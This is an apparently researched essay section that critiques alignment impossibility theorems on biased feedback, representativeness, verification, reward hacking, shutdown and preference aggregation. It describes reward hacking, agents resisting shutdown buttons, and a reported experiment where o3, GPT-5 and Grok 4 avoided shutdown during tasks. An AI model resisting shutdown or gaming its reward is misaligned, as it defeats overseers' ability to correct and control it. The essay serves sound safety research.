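Suppose that for 5% of prompts, people have to choose between a short answer and a long one. In the first world the short answer is really better for all these prompts, and in the second world the long one is. The two worlds are otherwise the same. A learner shows raters n randomly chosen prompts and sees which answers they prefer, but the raters are biased on the 5%. Gaikwad's bound states that, in at least one of the worlds, the learner's expected loss is at least

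(γ/4) · exp(−n·α·κ(ε))

Here α is the share of problem prompts, and γ is the loss from acting on the wrong world. The bias strength ε is how far the raters' choices lean from 50:50. The function κ(ε) measures how much one label on a problem prompt helps distinguish the worlds. If raters choose the short answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, ε is 0.1 and κ is 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081.

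About n·α of the labels concern problem prompts, and each carries κ units of information. A standard inequality in statistics implies that, in at least one world, the learner picks the wrong world with probability at least exp(−n·α·κ)/4. Multiplying this probability by γ gives the bound.

Let α be 0.05, ε 0.1 and γ 0.04, and suppose we want an expected loss of at most 0.001. The bound is 0.01 when n is zero, so the exponential factor has to fall to a tenth, which takes at least 568 queries. Reaching 0.0001 takes at least 1,136, because each tenfold reduction requires another 568.

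Gaikwad's abstract describes the result very differently, stating that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" and giving the number as exp(n·α·ε²). But in the bound, the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, so a small loss requires few samples. The expression also can't be the number of samples needed, because n is already a number of samples, and with n = 568 the expression equals about 1.3.

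### What the oracle adds

According to the abstract, a learner can avoid the exponential barrier with a *calibration oracle*, a source that identifies the prompts on which feedback is unreliable. The learner then uses on the order of 1/(α·ε²) queries.

Suppose the learner in the example knows which prompts are the problem ones and how the raters lean in each world. It collects m labels on these prompts and follows the majority. A standard bound on majority votes limits the chance that the majority points to the wrong world to at most exp(−2mε²), so about 184 labels bring the expected loss down to 0.001. Only one prompt in twenty is a problem prompt, so the learner needs about 3,689 random prompts to find that many.

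Any method without the oracle needs at least 568 queries, while 3,689 are certainly enough for the method with it. These bounds are consistent, but the theorem doesn't establish any advantage for the oracle. For small ε, κ(ε) is close to 8ε², so both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(α·ε²), and neither is exponential in any parameter.

The oracle isn't necessary in this example. The bound covers every learner, including one designed for these two worlds. Such a learner can have the prompts on which the worlds differ built in, so it can count the votes there without the oracle and finish after the same 3,689 prompts.

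An exponential result would need another quantity to grow. For example, a problem might arise only when a prompt has one particular combination of d yes-or-no features. If all combinations are equally common, α is 1/2^d, and each extra feature doubles the number of random prompts needed to find the problem. But the average loss over all prompts would also become tiny, so the theorem would have to measure the loss on the problem prompts alone.

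### When more labels don't help

Whether the labels carry any information depends on how the raters' bias relates to the truth, and the rule for generating labels allows two readings. In the first, raters in both worlds tend to choose the worse answer. In the second, they lean towards the long answer whatever the truth is, so when the true reward flips, the error flips with it:

| Reading | Short answer is better | Long answer is better |
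|---|---|---|
| Raters favour the worse answer | 60% choose long | 60% choose short |
| Raters favour the long answer | 60% choose long | 60% choose long |

On the first reading, the labels are informative because a learner that knows the raters are usually wrong on these prompts can count their votes and choose the opposite of the majority. The numbers 568 and 3,689 apply to this case.

On the second reading, the two worlds produce exactly the same labels, so κ is zero, the exponential factor stays at 1, and no number of queries reduces the loss. The learner will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even if it guesses at random.

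This second case seems to be what Gaikwad had in mind, because it explains why more of the same feedback wouldn't help and why the oracle would. The claim could be stated as follows:

- **Without an oracle:** for every learner that sees only raters' choices, and for every number of queries, there is a world in which its expected loss is at least γ/2.
- **With an oracle:** a learner that is also told on which prompts raters are more often wrong than right can make its expected loss as small as it likes with enough queries.

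In the example, the loss without an oracle is at least 0.02, twenty times the target, even after a billion queries. The oracle indicates whether to follow the majority or reverse it, and with it about 3,689 random prompts are again enough. No number of queries is enough without the oracle, which is a stronger barrier than the exponential one in the paper's abstract.

The corrected claim has a close predecessor in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which considers an observer trying to infer what a person wants from what they do. The same behaviour could come from someone pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their way of planning. They also show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because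 it can't rule out wrong explanations that would lead to large losses. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those can't come from observation alone. Gaikwad's oracle is one way to supply that information.

The corrected claim doesn't cover optimisation pressure or changed conditions, so it doesn't rescue the trilemma. It also assumes that raters may be wrong more often than right on some prompts, and that nobody knows which prompts those are. If developers could establish that raters are right at least 60% of the time on every kind of prompt, they could rule out the first world, where the short answer is better but most raters choose the long one, and the labels would be enough. Evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether people who got the long answer went on to solve their problem, could also distinguish the worlds.

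## Trilemmas about cost: representing everyone and certifying alignment

In the corrected version of Gaikwad's claim, a billion labels are no better than none, because they all share the same unknown bias. Other alignment writers claim only that a system with all three properties would need more data or computing power than anyone could obtain. Such a claim can matter just as much in practice, but it has to specify which requirement grows and how fast.

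### Representing a global population

Sahoo and colleagues describe a company whose raters in San Francisco call a response helpful because it is direct, while its raters in Tokyo call it harmful because it is impolite. Adding more kinds of raters makes the reward model noisier, and the usual remedy for noise pulls the system back towards the majority. To turn this into a trilemma, they define three properties:

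- **ε-representativeness:** Each person assigns a value to a policy. The average over the population differs by at most ε from the estimate that the developers derive from their reward model.
- **Polynomial tractability:** The numbers of samples and computing steps grow no faster than a fixed power, such as a square or a cube, of the problem's size and the required accuracy.
- **δ-robustness:** When conditions change, the policy's average value stays at or above a minimum, V_min, with probability at least 1 − δ. The changes include attacks, corrupted training data and drift over time.

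They claim that no procedure can have all three for small ε and δ if the population and the range of possible changes are large enough. Their lower bound on the number of computing steps is a constant times

κ · 2^d / (ε² · n · δ)

where d is the number of dimensions of context. The main text gives no derivation of this bound and doesn't define κ. The bound also behaves strangely. Sahoo and colleagues use n elsewhere for the size of the population, and a larger n makes the bound smaller, so it is 8,000 times lower for 8 billion people than for one million. Another formula in the paper makes the number of samples at least proportional to the population divided by ε². For 8 billion people and an ε of 0.01, that comes to 80 trillion, but the abstract puts the requirement at 10 to 100 million.

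Sahoo and colleagues call these results "complexity sketches" in their discussion of limitations, and say that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. "Complexity sketches" seems a better description than the abstract's "we prove".

### How many people it takes to estimate an average

The first definition has little to do with representing people who disagree. Suppose a policy is worth 1 to 80% of people and 0 to everyone else. If the developers estimate its average value at 0.8, the policy counts as perfectly representative, though it is useless to 20% of people. A policy that everyone hates also counts as representative, as long as the developers know this. Developers can therefore improve representativeness by running a better survey, without changing the policy.

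Such a survey needs fairly few people. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. If values lie between 0 and 1 and we ask n random people, the chance of an error above ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01, this bound falls to 5% at about 18,400 people. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for one city or the whole world.

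The number of ratings needed doesn't depend on the number of contexts either. If a person's value for a policy is an average over the contexts in which they might use it, we can show each person one response from one random context, and 18,400 ratings are still enough.

The inequality requires a random sample, but according to Sahoo and colleagues, developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, mostly from educated people in rich Western countries. A random sample of ten thousand people would reduce the error to about 0.014, so the main problem is who the raters are, and using ten million raters from the same narrow group wouldn't fix it.

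More people are necessary if the estimates have to be accurate for many policies at once. This matters because training searches for the policy with the highest estimate, and so tends to find one whose estimate is too high. To be 95% sure that K different averages are all accurate, it is enough to ask ln(40K)/(2ε²) people, assuming that each person's answers reveal how they would value every policy:

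| What must be accurate to within 0.01 | Random people who are enough |
|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 18,400 |
| A million policies at once | 87,500 |
| Every possible setting of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters | 55 trillion |
| One policy, measured separately in 1,000 groups | 53 million (53,000 per group) |

The third number exceeds the number of people alive. But it is only an upper limit on the number needed, and neural networks usually learn from far less data than such formulas suggest. It also grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of parameters. Developers who only want to know how good the finished policy is can instead ask a fresh sample of 18,400 people.

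The last row best supports the paper's figure of 10 to 100 million samples, since a developer needs roughly that many to learn how well a policy serves each of 1,000 groups. A better definition of representativeness could require the policy to provide at least some minimum value to every group. (Whether any policy can satisfy groups that disagree is a question for social choice theory.) Checking this requirement would take many samples, but doubling the number of groups would only slightly more than double the number needed.

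### A trivial solution and a missing assumption

The trilemma as stated has a trivial counterexample: a model that always returns the same harmless sentence. Suppose its average value to people is 0.3 under all conditions, and V_min is 0.2. The model is perfectly robust and needs no training, and a survey of 18,400 people is enough to make it representative.

Raising V_min to 0.9 would exclude this model. But if V_min is so high that no policy can reach it, more computation doesn't help, and the claim is no longer about how much computation is needed. A theorem about that has to assume that a good policy exists and prove that finding it takes a lot of computation. Checking a policy for robustness takes comparatively little, because the changes in the definition are random. If someone can measure the policy's average value after each change, about 3,000 changes without a failure establish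 a δ of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

We would get a real exponential bound by also assuming that the good response in one context gives no information about the good response in any other. Suppose a context consists of d yes-or-no features, and each of the 2^d contexts has one good response and one bad one. A developer then needs feedback from a large share of the contexts to choose good responses much more often than chance. With 20 features, there are about a million contexts.

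But people's values follow patterns. Someone who dislikes rudeness in emails probably dislikes it in text messages too. Learning works by exploiting such patterns, and Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend research that would replace 2^d with a fixed power of d. How much this helps depends on how much structure human values have, which is an empirical question.

### Why verification can be hard

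A developer who has found a good policy may still want proof that it is good. Agarwal's trilemma is that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The first version, from March 2026, used "generality" instead of completeness and described three barriers, while the May version describes two.

Existing tools achieve two of the three. Solvers such as Reluplex are sound and complete for simple specifications, but they may take exponential time. Bound-propagation tools are sound and fast but fail to certify some safe inputs. A verifier that always answers "aligned" is trivially complete and fast. Agarwal also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as complete and fast, because developers can quickly accept every system whose reward score passes a threshold. This stretches the definition of completeness, since an aligned system may score below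 the threshold.

Agarwal calls the first obstacle the semantic barrier. For ordinary networks, it concerns ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking such networks against linear specifications is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, such as an input that makes the network violate its specification, can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved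 it.

For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a chatbot is aligned. For any program P, we can write a chatbot that first runs P and then, if P stops, answers every question well. If a chatbot that never answers counts as misaligned, this one is aligned exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which the halting theorem rules out.

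Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. As Agarwal notes, deployed language models have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In principle, someone could test such a model on every prompt. If a prompt can contain up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), each with 100,000 possible values, this would take about 10^500,000 tests.

The semantic barrier alone is enough for the trilemma, because it implies that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. But for ordinary networks, it applies to fewer properties than Agarwal claims. The paper applies it to any non-trivial property, but "the output for this one input is positive" is non-trivial, and a single run can check it. The proof by Katz and colleagues is about specifications that cover a range of inputs.

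### A verifier that reads the parameters

The second obstacle, the statistical barrier, rests on an indistinguishability argument. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on every input tested.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that interval has to give both systems the same verdict.

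But a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and fast. Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, and tools like Reluplex read a network's parameters. The proof of the statistical barrier implicitly assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs. Even then, testing the single input 0.05 separates the two systems.

Under a related bound, a verifier with n queries wrongly rejects aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine queries, that is at least 5% of all possible values. In the proof, an adversary places the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries. Developers normally know what they are checking for, so they can choose the queries after the boundary is set.

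The statistical barrier therefore applies to outsiders who can query a system but not inspect it. It doesn't support Agarwal's claim that solving the computational problem would leave a second, independent obstacle. If a fast method for NP-complete problems existed, a verifier with access to a ReLU network's parameters could use it to check the network against linear specifications without test inputs.

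### The measured frontier

Agarwal also measured how much a fast, sound verifier can certify in practice. The test network had two inputs, 32 ReLU units and one output. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 throughout the safe region, where both inputs are between 0.5 and 1.

The verifier used interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input, then calculates a range for each unit and for the output. If the lower end of the output range is at least 0.5, the whole region meets the specification. One calculation can thus cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

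The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how parts of the calculation depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives a range from −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. On the test network, it certified regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for larger ones. For the whole square, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002.

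These numbers show the limits of interval bounds and are weak evidence about other fast methods. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The formula is linear within each region, so a program could check all of them exactly in a fraction of a second. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so an exact check might also find that it breaks its specification somewhere. If it does, the verifier was right not to certify the whole square.

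### Systems that are easy to check

Like the halting theorem, a hardness proof does not rule out certifying a particular network, and developers need to check only the one they build. To make this easier, they might use small components, restrict the inputs or develop a proof alongside the system.

But nobody builds today's largest models this way. Training sets the parameters without regard to whether anyone can check them, and restricting a model to make it easier to check may make it less capable. A developer with something to hide could choose a network that is hard to check. There is also no agreed formal specification of alignment to check a model against. These are good reasons to expect verification to be difficult, but they are facts about current methods and don't follow from NP-hardness.

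*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) explicitly assumes worst-case verification, under which a system counts as safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophic harm. This is sensible if attackers choose the inputs. But this standard concerns the worst input to a given system, while a hardness proof concerns the worst case over systems, so some systems can still be easy to verify. For example, a model that always returns the same harmless sentence is safe for every input, and this is easy to check.

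Yao claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which makes it the complement of an NP-complete problem. One bad input quickly shows that a system is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a system is safe. Yao adds four other barriers and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

Some of these arguments are weak. One barrier is that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a policy picked at random has zero probability of being safe. This doesn't make safe policies hard to find, since whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers and are easy to find.

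Another theorem states that the tolerable alignment error falls to zero as capability, C, grows. It assumes only that the acceptable risk of catastrophe keeps falling, but a risk of 1% + 1/C keeps falling forever and stays above 1%. The proof sketch adds the assumption that acceptable risk falls to zero. Even then, the conclusion fails if small enough errors never cause a catastrophe.

Yao ends with a "strategic trilemma" in which the field must choose between limiting capability, accepting risk that it can't rule out, and inventing new approaches to safety. These are options rather than properties, so the hardness results don't show that any two are compatible or that all three conflict.

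### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

The bounds so far would matter much less if computing were free. Nayebi (2025) proves one that applies even to agents with unlimited computing power, because it counts the bits they have to exchange. N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different information and different beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages until their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs at least a constant times

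M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, because learning about one may not help with another. The N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. If AI systems have to agree only with the people who oversee them, and not with each other, the dependence can fall to N. Precision is cheap, since making ε a thousand times smaller adds only about ten bits to the logarithm.

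If the constant is 1, and one person and one AI system have to agree on a thousand objectives to within 0.001, the bound is about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. For a million objectives, it is 5 megabytes. So the lower bound alone is not much of an obstacle unless the number of objectives is extremely large, as it would be if each of 2^50 contexts had its own objective.

The methods that Nayebi can guarantee to work take far longer. Even for agents with unlimited computing power, they take time proportional to the number of possible states of the task, which can double with each added feature. Agents with realistic computing limits are exponentially slower.

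One way to reduce the resources needed is to agree on fewer objectives. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a core of about 30 values from human rights in place of a million cultural preferences, which would make Nayebi's bound more than 30,000 times smaller. Someone would have to decide which values to leave out, because the theorem doesn't determine that.

Nayebi also recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would do the most damage. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million cases, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. A tester who knows what to look for can create the situation deliberately.

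## Alignment impossibility theorems with exact terms

Many of the trilemmas above use loosely defined terms or have proofs that don't support their conclusions. Researchers have proved theorems with exact terms about three narrower worries: that a system trained on a flawed score will learn bad behaviour, that an agent with a goal will resist shutdown, and that many people's preferences can't be combined into one. In each case, dropping one assumption reopens the question.

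### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy reward by doing something people don't want. For example, an AI steering a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This example doesn't settle whether an imperfect proxy is safe if it only leaves out details.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined this hope with a strict definition. The value J of a policy is the total reward it can expect. A proxy is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

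J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*. Only the order of the policies matters, so adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, although it changes Gaikwad's alignment gap. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same value when the true reward ranks one higher. A proxy is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and *equivalent* to the true reward if it ranks all policies the same way.

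Suppose an assistant can respond to a request in three ways:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 3 |
| Partial answer | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

If the assistant must always respond in the same way, it has three possible policies. The proxy gives a partial answer and a refusal the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable.

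Now suppose the assistant can choose at random. If it gives a full answer a quarter of the time and otherwise refuses, its value is 1.5 under both rewards. Switching to this policy from always giving partial answers raises the proxy value from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5, so allowing random choice makes the same proxy hackable.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to every environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose a set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. Then, unless the true reward is trivial, every unhackable proxy on that set is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. So do the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, so considering only those policies doesn't avoid the result.

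The proof relies on a policy's value being an average of its rewards, weighted by how often the policy earns each one. We can picture the assistant's random policies as points in a triangle with the three responses at its corners. Policies with the same true value lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The same is true of proxy value. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing inside the triangle there are two policies that the true and proxy rewards rank in opposite orders. If the lines run in the same direction, the two rankings are either identical or exactly reversed, and a reversed ranking is hackable.

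However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, Theorem 2 states that there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Gradually turning the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first tie between policies produces such a proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out an exception to the theorem. Suppose the assistant has three policies: always answer fully, always refuse, and choose between the two by tossing a fair coin. The coin toss's value is always halfway between the values of the other two, so if any two policies tie, all three do. Every non-trivial proxy therefore gives either the true ranking or its reverse. The theorem also fails for a set of two policies. The repaired version describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and requires that these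 descriptions don't all lie on one line. In Lakatos's terms, the guilty lemma was that the path to the opposite reward can always avoid a point where all policies tie.

### From reversed rankings to harm

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to agents that plan using a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to. A world model is *exploitable* if it reverses the true order of two policies. Again, if the set of policies includes all the small changes around some policy, every non-trivial world model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking is exploitable.

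A graded version ignores reversals unless both differences in value exceed some tolerance, ε. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any next event, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Reversals above the tolerance are then impossible if the agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it plans, is at most

½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing δ to 0.01%. Any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with the same error, so the formula gives the exact worst-case limit.

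Skalse's definition differs greatly from the everyday worry about reward hacking, because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not training ever finds that pair. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict, since a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable. They make no assumption about the order in which training tries policies because training is hard to predict.

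*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good one needs a threshold, so that hacking occurs only when true reward falls below it. Another option is to consider fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. This guarantee is modest, but it addresses whether optimisation leaves people worse off than the reference policy would.

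*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reward hacking will happen, not just that it could. It adapts an economic model of workers with several tasks. An agent with limited effort will put too little of it into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. One of the five axioms is that optimisation is effective, which Skalse and colleagues declined to assume.

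### When an agent interferes with its shutdown button

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the worry about shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions change only the probability that someone presses the button. Suppose a robot will make 10 paperclips if it shuts down after an hour and 240 if it runs all day. The chance of an early shutdown is 50% if the robot leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one.

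The First Theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
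- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. With the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed. The proof treats all three actions as gambles between these two prospects, so the agent chooses the action most likely to lead to the one it prefers.

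An agent with no preference between the two prospects might leave the button alone, but such agents are rare if preferences are *complete*. Completeness means that an agent with no preference between two options is exactly indifferent, so any improvement to one of them creates a preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between making 10 paperclips before being shut down in an hour and making 50 before being shut down in a day. If the day would yield 51 instead, the agent tries to prevent the early shutdown, and if it would yield 49, the agent tries to cause it.

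The Second Theorem makes this argument precise, and Thornley takes it to suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to control the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger ones. In the preprint's abstract, Thornley wrote that the theorems "show" that agents will often interfere, but the published version uses "suggest". "Suggest" is better, because a proof can't establish how often real agents meet the conditions.

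### Dropping completeness

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. People have these too. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Thornley's agents have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. They choose at random between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them is. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is.

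Suppose the robot makes one fewer paperclip if it interferes with the button, regardless of when it shuts down. An ordinary maximiser expects 125 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 216 if it interferes, so it interferes. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each lifespan. Leaving the button alone yields 10 paperclips rather than 9 in the short life and 240 rather than 239 in the long one, so the agent leaves it alone, even though people don't share its goal of making paperclips.

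A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Someone who has mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. An agent that foresaw such trades might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for engineering purposes it only matters whether an agent can be trained to do it.

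Like Thornley's work, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up standard assumptions. It too argues for incomplete preferences, and for utilities in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.

### Objections to the shutdown theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A request suggests that something may be going badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the results may expect stopping to be better than continuing. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to tamper with the button after someone has asked it to stop, which violates the sixth condition. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if agents are badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them.

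Thorstad reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solving a list of maths problems were warned that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict disaster, but it doesn't make Thornley's proposal unnecessary. He intends it as a further safeguard in case developers fail to make agents care about human wishes or to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

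Thorstad also thinks the proposal reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can choose a short life and collect one coin, or a long life and collect 100. If it chooses at random, it collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. The researchers who trained such agents in simple grid worlds measured usefulness separately for each length, so this agent would still get the maximum usefulness score.

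With two equally likely lengths, the agent always collects at least half of what it could, but with a hundred it might collect only about 1%. The loss arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs. Some of the loss is intended, since Thornley wants to avoid agents that keep themselves running longer whenever this brings in more coins. But the loss could be a serious problem for a robot that has to recharge its own battery.

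### Arrow's theorem and learning from many people

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is the classic result about combining preferences. It covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive group ranking. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
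- **Independence:** The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** Nobody's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

To see why, call a set of people decisive if the group ranks X above Y whenever they all do. By unanimity, everyone together is decisive. Now split a decisive set with more than one member into two parts, and suppose people rank options A, B and C as follows:

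| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Part 1 | A, B, C |
| Part 2 | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts rank B above C, so the group must as well. If the group also ranks B above A, part 2 has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so part 1 has prevailed against everyone else. By independence, the part that prevailed always prevails on that pair, and a further step shows that it prevails on every pair, so this smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, a dictator.

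A reward model's scores amount to a complete group ranking. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) summarises two results about such models. Qiu (2025) proved Arrow-style impossibilities for systems that learn from a finite sample of preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that a linear reward model trained on comparisons can score a response above one that is better in every respect.

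Arrow's theorem may not apply if a rule can use the strength of people's preferences, because it can then rank responses by their average utility. An assistant also may not need a group ranking, since it can choose a response at random or answer different people differently. The theorem also doesn't measure how much people lose under any particular compromise.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures that loss. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and welfare is the average utility. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each response, and a training method learns a lottery from people's comparisons of responses. The method's *distortion* is the highest welfare any lottery could achieve divided by the welfare of the learned lottery, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves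 the highest possible welfare, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve as little as half.

Suppose 60% of users give response A a utility of 0.2 and response B a utility of 0.1, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 1. Average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.46 for B. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. A method that follows the majority then chooses A, even though B's average utility is about 3.8 times as high.

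Gölz and colleagues assume that people are less consistent. A person chooses the better of two responses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s·d)), where d is the difference in utility and s is the person's consistency. (They write β for s, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) With s = 1, the larger group chooses A only 52% of the time, while the smaller group chooses B 73% of the time, so B now wins 58% of comparisons. Inconsistent choices help here because they carry information about how strong a preference is.

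If each person makes one comparison and everyone gets the same lottery, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1)

for every population and number of responses. This is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. The proof is another indistinguishability argument, with populations that a learner can't tell apart from their comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback, which computes a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in comparisons, approaches this bound as the number of comparisons grows. If three equal groups have the rankings in the table above, it chooses each response with probability one third. The method can go wrong because comparisons give too much weight to weak preferences. At s = 5, a tiny difference in utility shifts the probability of a choice by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a difference of a whole unit shifts it by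 0.49. The ratio of these numbers, 2.5, is also the largest factor by which welfare can fall short.

Gölz and colleagues find that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse, and exponentially worse when the system has to stay close to its original behaviour. Comparing each method only with lotteries as close to the original as its own would give a method that changed nothing a perfect distortion of 1, so they don't use that comparison.

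### Guarantees for groups

Distortion can be low for the whole population even when some members get a bad result. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows a system to use information about each user. If half the users want one response and half want another, any single lottery gives an average utility of 0.5, but giving each half its favourite raises the average to 1.

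Twenty overlapping groups can create over a million combinations of memberships, but the algorithm avoids learning a separate lottery for each one. As the data grow, it achieves the same distortion bound for every listed group at once. The number of users it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for the whole population can require about a hundred times as many users overall. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

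The bound can't improve in general, because knowing a user's groups may reveal nothing about what the user wants. The guarantee compares each group with the best single lottery for that group, and that lottery may be bad for some of the group's members.

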